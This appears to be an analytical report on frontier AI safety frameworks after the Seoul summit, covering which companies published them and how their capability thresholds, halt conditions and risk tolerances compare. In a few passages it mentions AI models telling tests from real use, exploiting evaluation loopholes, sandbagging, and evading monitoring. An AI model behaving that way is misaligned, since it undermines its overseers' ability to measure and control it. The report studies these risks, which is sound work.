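# Frontier safety frameworks after the Seoul summit: what firms disclosed and how far outsiders can check it

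## What the companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises about severe risks from artificial intelligence. Sixteen companies made them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted. Four more companies joined in February 2025. Each signatory committed to publishing a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models, including the point at which it would consider a risk intolerable.

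The Seoul commitments carry no penalty, and the text names no body to police them. Any force they have comes from publication. In the UK government's press release announcing them, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI said he expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them in the same release but added that regulation would have to follow.

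### Models, tests and safeguards

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that can perform a wide range of tasks and that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. This threshold rises as models improve, so a model at the frontier in May 2024 is far behind it today. Because the commitments cover only frontier models, a signatory whose models lag behind the most advanced ones could argue that it has nothing to assess.

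A capability evaluation tests what a model can do in a dangerous field, most often biological weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests frontier models, Anthropic ran such evaluations before releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. It looked at how far access to the model helped novices, how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered a public set of biology questions. Evaluations reveal only the abilities that testers manage to bring out, so when this effort, called elicitation, is weak, a dangerous model looks harmless. Changes in the models have made elicitation harder. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use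 and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

A safeguard is a measure that lowers risk. Some protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft. Others block misuse, for example by training the model to refuse harmful requests or by filtering its inputs and outputs. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards after testing them and being unable to rule out that they would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

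Companies usually report such results in a system card, a document they publish with a model that describes its test results and safeguards. The framework is more general and should come first. It contains the company's rules, and the system card shows how the company applied them to one model. An outsider has to read both to check whether the company kept its word.

Under a frontier safety framework, a company must act if a model reaches a threshold, meaning a level of capability or risk that the company fixed beforehand. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) distinguishes three areas that a framework should cover: identifying and assessing risks, mitigating them, and governance. A framework also needs an evaluation trigger, the event or date that makes a new round of capability tests due. The trigger can be a planned release, a fixed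 interval, or growth in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are all frameworks in the sense of the Seoul commitments.

### Where the frameworks came from

ARC Evals, the research group that later became METR, set out the idea eight months before the summit in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). A developer would state in advance which dangerous capabilities its current protections could handle, test for those capabilities, and stop scaling up if the protections were no longer adequate. The group hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry, since development would halt only where tests found danger. It also wanted outsiders to be able to verify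 that a company was following its policy, "or notice if it isn't". It expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation.

Anthropic published its framework first, on 19 September 2023. It loosely modelled its "AI Safety Levels" on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories, with stricter requirements at each step, and accepted that it would have to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind (Anthropic, 2023). In October, while preparing for the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park, the British government described the same approach in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (UK government, 2023). OpenAI followed on 18 December with a beta version of its framework, which it called "a living document" (OpenAI, 2023). Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul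 summit. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described that version as exploratory, and the company aimed to have it fully in place by early 2025.

According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, the Seoul commitments drew on these three documents. The documents differed in strictness. Anthropic had accepted a pause, whereas Dragan and colleagues announced a mitigation plan that would weigh benefits against risks, without mentioning a halt. On this point the Seoul text matches Anthropic's position. All three companies have since revised their frameworks, and Anthropic's reached version 3.4 during 2026, according to the list in METR's *Published company policies*.

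### Eight paragraphs, read as duties

A commitment is checkable if an outsider with a stated level of access can tell whether the company kept it. Anyone can check whether a company has published its thresholds, but only people the company gives inside access can check whether it guards its model weights against theft.

The body of the Seoul commitments has eight numbered paragraphs. The right-hand column below lists evidence relevant to each duty; the commitments contain no such list.

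| Paragraph | What the company undertakes | What an outsider would look for |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | A dated risk assessment for each frontier model, finished before release |
| II | To set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it chose them, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close its models come | Thresholds with a rationale and examples; test results set against them |
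| III | To explain how it will find and apply safeguards that keep risk within the thresholds | Particular safeguards tied to particular thresholds |
| IV | To state the process it will follow at a threshold, and to refrain from developing or deploying a model whose risk it cannot keep below one | A written procedure; after a breach, a recorded decision and its grounds |
| V | To keep investing in its ability to do all this | Staff, spending or research, though the text sets no amount |
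| VI | To adhere to paragraphs I to V and assign roles and resources | Named roles with stated powers |
| VII | To be publicly transparent about how it implements the rest | Public reports, and a sign of what it has withheld |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | A statement covering risk assessment, the framework's adequacy and adherence to it |

Under Paragraph II, the companies *will* set thresholds and assess whether a model has breached them, but they only "should" explain the thresholds, give examples and seek outside input on them. A framework that sets thresholds without explaining them therefore falls short of the paragraph without violating it outright.

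Companies also have wide latitude in defining a threshold, which they may base on what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. One company might choose the point at which a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, while another might choose a specific yearly probability of a mass-casualty attack. Either choice reflects a risk tolerance, the most risk a company says it will accept, ideally given as a probability and a severity of harm. The Seoul text does not require a company to state one, which is a real gap if Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) are right. They argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company without a stated tolerance still has one, implicit in the safeguards it picks, but that outsiders can then hardly scrutinise it or notice if the company relaxes it. Their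 study is a scorecard, an outside body's grading of frameworks or safety practices against stated criteria.

Paragraph IV contains the boldest promise, a halt clause under which companies will stop developing or deploying a model if its safeguards are not good enough. It makes sense to cover development as well as deployment. The UK government had pointed out in 2023 that a dangerous model can do harm before release if it leaks, if someone steals it, or if the company's own staff use it.

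The companies promised to set up processes for going further "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Each company sets the threshold, chooses the tests and judges the remaining risk itself, so an outsider who sees only the final decision cannot tell whether the judgement was sound or just suited the company.

Paragraph IV makes no exception for competition. METR had suggested one in 2023, under which a developer could continue past its own limit if it thought the risk from rivals' scaling was unacceptably high, had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, and told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. A competitor clause is a provision like this, which lets a company judge its risk or relax its safeguards based on what other developers do. A signatory that includes one in its framework narrows its Seoul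 promise.

Paragraph I firmly commits companies to assessment before deployment, but to assessment before and during training only where "appropriate". It sets no interval or other trigger for evaluations. To fill this gap, Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposed that companies disclose the expected dates of a large training run in advance, along with the computation and data it will use and the capability level they expect to reach. Developers can roughly predict capability from the inputs, so these figures should be consistent. If they are not, outsiders have a reason to ask questions before the model exists.

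Paragraphs V and VI require much less. A company could satisfy paragraph V's "continually invest" with almost any budget. Paragraph VI commits companies to keep their other promises, and adds little beyond requiring them to assign roles. Paragraph VIII is precise but modest. Because of the words "if at all", a company can comply by explaining that no outsider takes part.

### Assessing, changing, withholding

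Any outside check depends on a sentence in the note on the word "thresholds": "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." The note does not specify who should be able to make that assessment. An internal test is enough if only the company must be able to tell, but outsiders would need a definite threshold and access to the results.

The UK government had been more exact seven months earlier. It wanted each threshold tied to concrete, testable results, so that different people would agree from the same evidence on whether a model had crossed it. It also conceded that the science of evaluation was too young for fixed tests to catch every risk reliably, and it allowed expert forecasts and unexpected findings as further evidence. Both points are sound, but they conflict, because a broad expert judgement may catch a danger that a fixed test misses but is harder for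 others to repeat. Even on its narrowest reading, though, the Seoul note rules out a threshold so vague that the company itself could not tell whether a model had crossed it.

Under the preamble, companies may change their approach as the science develops, but when they do they "will provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". This duty is among the easiest to check, because it takes only the old version, the new version and whatever the company published alongside. It is also undemanding, since the preamble sets no notice period, no standard for a good reason and no bar on weakening a safeguard. A company can drop a safeguard and still comply, as long as it publishes an explanation, which can be as short as a paragraph.

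Under paragraph VII, a company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. The first exception is easy to defend, since a full account of how a laboratory protects its model weights would help someone steal them. Belfield suggests that a company could say publicly whether its security is adequate and give the details to its home government. Similarly, under paragraph VII, companies "should" still share with trusted actors what they cannot publish.

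The exception for sensitive commercial information is more troublesome. As Belfield observes, companies must weigh that sensitivity against the public benefit of disclosure, so sensitivity alone does not justify silence if the public would gain a great deal. But each company does this weighing itself and doesn't have to list what it left out or on which ground, so outsiders may be unable to tell a permitted omission from a broken promise.

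### The signatories and the deadline

Nine of the sixteen original signatories are headquartered in the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven are Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), and Zhipu.ai (China) (TechRepublic, *AI Seoul Summit*). On 7 February 2025 the British government added four companies (MLex, 2025): the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did not sign. Seventeen Chinese developers had by then made a separate set of safety commitments at home, which *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) compares with the Seoul text.

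Headquarters matter because paragraph VII refers to a company's "home government", meaning the government of the country where it has its head office. For eleven of the twenty signatories, that is the United States. None has its head office in Britain, which brokered the text with South Korea, although Google signed for Google DeepMind, a laboratory based in London.

The frameworks were due by the next summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The original sixteen signatories had almost nine months to prepare theirs, and the four that joined later had three days. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework, by METR's count.

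## Who published a framework, and what counted as one

The count of twelve frameworks dates from March 2025 and did not change for the rest of that year. That month METR surveyed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia, and in December it surveyed the same twelve companies. No signatory that still lacked a framework in March, a month after the Paris summit, had published one by the end of the year.

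Not all twelve met the deadline. xAI had only a draft, in a file dated 20 February 2025, ten days after the Paris summit opened. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, dates the version that replaced it to 20 August. Magic and Nvidia, two of the twelve, were not among the original sixteen signatories, so at most nine of those sixteen had a finished framework at the deadline, and at most eleven of all twenty companies did. Three of the twelve frameworks predate the Seoul summit, so the promise can account for no more than nine.

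A stricter reading gives a lower number. METR counted documents, while The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, also judged their contents. On 19 February 2025 the group announced that ten of the original sixteen firms had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. The ten included Mistral AI, which had published nothing, and Meta, which had published a framework.

### The six without a framework

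In December 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online list, named six signatories that had not published a framework: 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which drew on evidence up to 3 June 2026, reported that Mistral and Zhipu still had not published one, two years after signing. The index does not cover the other four, so METR's list remains the latest evidence for them, and any of them could have published a framework since.

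Mistral made a similar promise when it signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, the code commits developers to establish a safety framework before they put a model on the market. But a framework that only regulators can read would not satisfy the Seoul commitments.

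Z.ai's missing framework matters more because its models are now so capable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, so the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded or add safeguards to them.

Z.ai was more careful with the next version. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company delayed releasing the weights for safety testing because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A good framework would have required a similar delay. But Z.ai had not published a threshold in advance, so outsiders could not tell which test results should delay a release and which should lead the company to withhold the weights permanently.

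A company can write a framework before it has a dangerous model. Magic did, naming the capabilities that would worry it and committing to develop detailed tests for them before deploying frontier coding models. METR has also drafted an example framework for developers that have not yet reached the frontier. Inflection AI or the Technology Innovation Institute might say that they have no frontier models, which Z.ai can hardly claim, but that would be a weak reason not to publish a framework.

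### IBM and Samsung

In March 2025, METR mentioned in a footnote that IBM and Samsung had published "similar documents" in response to the Seoul commitments. By December, it said that IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI. It counted neither company among the twelve.

IBM published *Trustworthy AI at scale* on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. The paper gives more details about the company's AI governance framework, which IBM said "aligns with the Seoul commitments' core objectives". But the signatories had promised something more specific, which the UK and Republic of Korea governments described as "a safety framework focused on severe risks". A general account of how IBM governs its AI may well be useful to its customers, but it does not specify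 at what point IBM would consider a model too dangerous to release, and METR was right to leave it out.

Samsung is harder to classify because its framework covers only on-device AI, which runs on a phone or an appliance instead of in a data centre. Models small enough for that are rarely among the most capable. If Samsung also develops frontier models, its framework omits the ones that the Seoul commitments concern. If it does not, the framework covers the models it actually makes, and its narrow scope matters little for catastrophic risk. Either way, it would be misleading to count Samsung as a company with a frontier framework.

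### What METR counted in the twelve

METR's survey lists nine elements that the frameworks have in common. METR first identified them in August 2024 in the documents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and then looked for them in the other nine companies' frameworks. The elements therefore reflect what three early companies chose to write, and they only partly match the Seoul paragraphs. The table gives METR's count for each element, out of twelve frameworks.

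| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 | Companies without it in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security of model weights | 11 | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 11 | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full elicitation in tests | 7 | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
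| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 | None |
| Updating the framework | 12 | 12 | None |

Six companies had all nine elements in December: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. By METR's reading, they were also the only ones of the twenty Seoul signatories whose frameworks set conditions for halting both development and deployment, as paragraph IV of the commitments calls for. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that four of the six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had since weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally.

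Cohere's framework had the fewest elements, with four. It concentrates on risks to the businesses that use Cohere's models, including malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Some of these harms are grave, but they are not the mass-casualty events that most of the other frameworks address. The document has no capability thresholds or conditions for halting, so it contains little of what the Seoul text describes. The main reasons to count it are its title and the fact that Cohere published it as a response to the Seoul promise.

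METR groups Nvidia with Cohere because both emphasise the risks of particular fields of use instead of focusing solely on catastrophe. The resemblance is only partial. Nvidia's list of potential risks includes cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as large-scale discrimination, and METR found that Nvidia had set conditions for halting development. Nvidia sorts models into risk categories by what they can do, how people will use them and how autonomously they act, but it sets no capability threshold.

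METR found no capability thresholds in Naver's framework either, though the framework addresses loss of control and the use of AI to make biochemical weapons. Paragraph II also allows other kinds of threshold, which METR was not looking for, so this is not necessarily a breach. Naver sets conditions for halting deployment and a schedule for evaluations, so its framework is closer than Cohere's to what the signatories promised.

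The number of companies that published a framework depends on the definition. It is fourteen if any document written in response to the Seoul summit counts, twelve by METR's definition, nine if a framework must include capability thresholds, and six if it must also include conditions for both kinds of halt.

#### Presence and strength

METR recorded whether each element was present but did not grade its strength. OpenAI and xAI therefore both count as having capability thresholds. OpenAI wrote that it does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. xAI described thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize", so it could ignore all of them without contradicting itself. Magic also counts, although it called its capability levels illustrative.

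Three of the elements are even easier to meet because METR defined them as *intentions*. Elicitation is the intention to run tests that do not underestimate a model, accountability is the intention to set up oversight, and updating is the intention to revise the document periodically. A company can meet these definitions without having done anything yet. This may be why all twelve have accountability and updating, the two elements that are easiest to write down. METR warned that including a document in its index did not mean it endorsed the contents.

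Small changes in the counts also need careful interpretation. Between March and December, METR added xAI to the companies with conditions for halting deployment, after xAI had replaced its draft with a finished version. METR also added Cohere to those with safeguards on deployment and Nvidia to those with conditions for halting development, but it lists no revision of either company's document. METR may have read the texts differently the second time. Whether a vague sentence amounts to a commitment is a matter of judgement, and two careful readers could disagree by one or two companies on most rows of the table.

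The table also doesn't show whether a published framework is in operation yet. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute recorded the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as published but still being implemented.

### Clauses that leave room to depart

Some companies reserved the right to depart from their own frameworks. Google DeepMind's reservation was the broadest, because its clause about competitors applies to the whole document. In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published shortly before the Paris summit, the company argued that certain safeguards lose much of their value to society unless all developers of comparably capable systems apply them. It described these safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and said its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

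The reasoning has some merit for security, because even perfect protection of one company's weights achieves less if a thief can take an equally capable model from a rival. But it does not apply to everything in a framework. If Google DeepMind tests a model for dangerous capabilities and reports the results, the public learns something about that model regardless of what other companies do.

Meta's reservation was narrower. Its first framework promised to restrict access to a dangerous model to a small number of experts and to protect it against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta decides what is commercially practicable, and strong security is always expensive, so an outsider could hardly ever show that it had fallen short. The reservation covered only security measures, not Meta's commitment to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold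 and the company could not mitigate the risk.

The February 2026 version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains a more ordinary caveat. Microsoft expects to revise the document significantly as the technology and the science of risk management advance. The Seoul commitments allow such revisions. Google DeepMind, by contrast, warned that it might not follow the rules it already had.

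Some frameworks bind a company only while its rivals are bound, or only as far as business permits. The Seoul text contains neither exception, so these frameworks may not fulfil the Seoul promise. A sceptic would say that a company with such a framework has done little more than describe what it would have done anyway. On this view the documents are statements of intent and the companies should have labelled them as such, though they may still be useful, for instance as a model for later regulation. A defender would reply that the commitments were voluntary from the start, and that an open reservation is more honest than an absolute promise the company does not expect to keep.

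The defence holds for publication, because a framework with a disclaimer is still a framework and readers can take the disclaimer into account. But it fails for paragraph IV, because a company that might go ahead when others have done so has not promised to halt. Vague commitments also leave companies' options open, and Stelling and colleagues found those in the twelve frameworks so vague that it was difficult to determine whether companies had kept them.

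### Developers that never signed

Several of the largest Chinese developers did not sign the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, had neither signed nor published a framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Moonshot did not sign either, although its Kimi K3 was the leading open-weight model when Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

DeepSeek and Alibaba were, however, among the seventeen signatories of China's own AI Safety Commitments, which a state-backed industry alliance sponsored in December 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found the language similar to that of the Seoul text. Both sets of signatories promised to test for severe threats by simulating attacks, to be transparent about what their frontier models can and cannot do, and to build organisations that keep the models secure. An update in July 2025 added a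 pledge to strengthen assessment of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed. But none of the pledges that Zhang and colleagues quote would require a company to publish thresholds or to say when it would halt.

Chinese law requires developers of public-facing generative AI to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues note that these rules mainly cover content and ordinary security, with much less on catastrophic risks, and they recommend making frontier safety frameworks mandatory. Chinese companies could base theirs on a model framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks, with detailed thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control.

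A company without a framework may still test its models. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to replicate themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but it did not publish the results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found published safety results for only 31. Only nine models had results available by the day of launch.

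Many of the 857 were surely too old or too weak to need tests for catastrophic risks, so the percentage exaggerates the problem. It is also little help in judging the effect of signing at Seoul, because the nine companies include two signatories, Z.ai and MiniMax, and seven companies that never signed, including DeepSeek and Alibaba.

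## How the frameworks define a dangerous level of capability

Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, and the same dangers recur in most of them: AI that helps people make biological weapons, AI that carries out cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. The companies agree much less about the point at which a model becomes dangerous, or even about what a threshold should measure.

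### Which dangers have a threshold

When METR compared the nine companies' frameworks in December 2025, Meta's and G42's covered the fewest risks. Meta tracked cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and G42 tracked cyberattacks and biological threats. Google DeepMind's framework covered the most. It tracked cyberattacks, AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also tracked harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Every company except Meta, G42 and xAI tracked AI research.

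Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for new ones. The third covers misaligned AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets, and the fourth covers the automation of research. None covers cyberattacks, although METR had listed cyber operations among the dangers in version 2.2. This gap is surprising because OpenAI placed a model at its highest level for cybersecurity for the first time that year.

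OpenAI is unusually open about how it chooses which dangers get thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets them only for dangers that meet five conditions. The harm must be plausible, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability that would cause it. Three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Five others are "research categories" without thresholds, including nuclear and radiological weapons, self-replication, and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in tests. The measurement condition is awkward because even a grave danger gets no threshold if nobody can yet measure it.

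OpenAI now has two documents with thresholds. It published the second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 to show how it complies with Californian and European rules, and described the older one as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the risks covered. It sets three tiers for loss of control. At the highest, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and is so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably rule out evasion. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. It has set no tiers for manipulation, which it thinks monitoring after release may handle better than tests beforehand.

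A list of known dangers can omit one that nobody has thought of. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

### Four ways of drawing the line

#### A described capability

Most companies describe in words what a dangerous model could do. OpenAI has two levels. A model is "High" if it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it would create "a qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent". For biological and chemical risks, a High model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known threat. A Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or, once connected to laboratory equipment, could engineer a pathogen from start to finish without human intervention.

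Google DeepMind's equivalents are its Critical Capability Levels. The company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. In version 3.0 of its framework, as quoted by METR, a model reaches the first CBRN level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" that results in additional expected harm on a severe scale. Uplift is the extra help a model gives an attacker.

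For known biological weapons, the frameworks describe the person a model might help in fairly similar terms. OpenAI's novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's threshold concerns significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and Microsoft's High level, in the wording METR quoted, concerns "meaningful uplift" to someone with a comparable education. G42 chose an individual with only introductory experience of biology. But none of these passages gives a number for "meaningful" or "significant". Suppose that 5% of novices in a trial complete a task without the model and 10% complete it with the model. The model has doubled the success rate, but 90% of novices still fail with its help, so readers could reasonably disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold.

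OpenAI had to apply such a description in August 2026, when it was testing a model called Astra. The company's Critical level for cybersecurity covers a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached it.

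In the earlier announcement, OpenAI tightened its controls because it could not show that Astra was below the threshold, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the same practice for other cases. OpenAI therefore applies a lower threshold than the one it published. This is safer, but outsiders cannot tell how much doubt OpenAI needs before it treats a model as having crossed the threshold. The published wording may also change soon, because OpenAI announced on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

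#### A threat scenario

In the framework that METR surveyed, Meta started from catastrophic outcomes and listed, under each, scenarios that could cause it. One outcome was the spread of high-impact biological weapons among highly skilled people, and one of its scenarios was a well-resourced group obtaining such a weapon and scaling up its production. A model reached the critical threshold if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the scenarios.

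This approach ties the threshold to a specific harm. A model may know a lot about virology without making any listed scenario possible, and Meta would then have no reason to restrict it. However, the assessor has to judge what a particular group of attackers could do with and without the model. That judgment depends partly on test results and partly on assumptions about the attackers, and outsiders would need Meta's reasoning to check those assumptions.

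#### A test score

METR observed that Magic and xAI relied much more on numbers than the other companies. Magic decided it would need a full system of tests for dangerous capabilities once a model scored 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. Under xAI's August 2025 framework, a model was acceptable for deployment if it answered fewer than one in twenty "restricted queries", meaning requests for dangerous help.

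Anyone who can use a model can run a public test on it, so an outsider could check Magic's threshold almost as well as Magic could. But the score is only loosely related to the danger. Skill at programming problems makes a model more useful to a hacker, but a score of 50% is not enough to predict what the hacker would achieve. xAI's number instead measures how often a model refuses, so a very capable model with a good filter passes while a weak one without a filter fails. The result also depends on which queries xAI includes.

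Companies that describe capabilities in words also use test scores, though they may not publish them. OpenAI runs automated tests before each deployment and has set in advance the scores that would suggest a model may have reached a new tier, but the tier tables in its *Frontier Governance Framework* do not include those scores. OpenAI treats a high score as a reason to look further, not as proof, and then consults experts and weighs all the evidence. An outsider can therefore see the tier descriptions and OpenAI's conclusion, but not the preset scores.

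#### An amount of harm

The remaining approach specifies how bad an outcome must be. xAI's framework covered events that cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 500 people would meet xAI's threshold but not the Preparedness Framework's. It would also meet the threshold in OpenAI's other document, which covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

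OpenAI explains the discrepancy by saying that one document sets out its own approach to the most serious risks, while the other meets legal requirements. It says it chose a high bar so that the gravest risks would get proportionate attention. Anthropic gives no figure in its general definition of catastrophic risk, which it illustrates with existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It is more specific about new chemical and biological weapons, where its concern is events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic.

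### How much risk is too much

An amount of harm, such as a hundred deaths, can serve as a limit only if the company also states a probability, because every capable model has some chance of contributing to a disaster. No test can show that a model has crossed a threshold of a hundred deaths. A full risk tolerance would combine the two. In a hypothetical case, a company might promise to keep the yearly chance that its models contribute to an attack killing more than a thousand people below one in ten thousand.

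Stelling and colleagues propose that companies base their thresholds on a numerical risk tolerance. A company would choose measurable indicators of a model's risk, such as its score on a test of hacking ability, and of how well the company's safeguards work. If the risk indicator reached a certain level, the safeguard indicator would have to reach a certain level too. The company would also publish the modelling that explains why this pair keeps the risk below its tolerance, and would leave a margin for error.

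None of the twelve frameworks stated a risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on quantitative thresholds. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition, either in numbers or in words.

OpenAI has since gone a little further by estimating, under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, both the probability and the severity of harm from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But it does not say how high a probability it would accept, only that it will not deploy a model while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels". Anthropic must instead explain in its regular risk reports whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. Weighing the two is reasonable, but without a ceiling on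 risk, Anthropic can accept more risk as it expects greater benefits.

A numerical tolerance would have weaknesses too. Nobody has good data on how often AI-assisted pandemics would occur, so any estimate would rely heavily on expert opinion. A company could also choose a generous limit and meet it easily. But outsiders could still scrutinize the limit, which they can't do when it is implicit.

### Compared with what?

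Most thresholds concern what a model adds, so they need a baseline to compare it with. OpenAI's High threshold for biology measures help against "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". The baseline for Google DeepMind's CBRN level is a world without generative AI. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. Meta's phrase "uniquely enable" doesn't set a date for the baseline, and on a natural reading it covers only what attackers could not do with anything else available at the time, including a rival's model.

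The choice of baseline can greatly change how dangerous a model appears. Suppose, hypothetically, a novice would need 30 weeks to prepare an attack with a known pathogen using the tools of 2021, 11 weeks using a rival's public model, and 10 weeks using a company's new model. The new model makes the novice three times as fast as the 2021 tools do, but only 10% faster than the rival's model does.

| Threshold | Baseline | Gain in speed | Does the new model cross it? |
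|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High for biology | Tools of 2021 | 3 times | Probably, if making the attack faster counts as enabling it |
| Google DeepMind, first CBRN level | No generative AI | About 3 times | Probably, if the speed adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Best AI models of 2023 | 3 times at most | No, because the pathogen is a known one |
| Meta, critical | Whatever else is available | 10% | No, because the rival's model already makes the attack feasible |
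| Magic, test score | None | Irrelevant | Only the score matters |
| xAI, amount of harm | None | Irrelevant | Impossible to say without a probability |

The same model would count as dangerous under OpenAI's framework but not under Meta's, even if both companies got the same results from the same tests.

There is a good argument for Meta's choice, since withholding the new model would delay attackers by only a week if they can already use the rival's. But every company can make the same argument in turn. Ten successive releases that each made attackers 10% faster than the last would make them about 2.6 times as fast overall, yet none would cross a threshold that compares each model with its predecessor. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure risk against their competitors can weaken their standards together over time.

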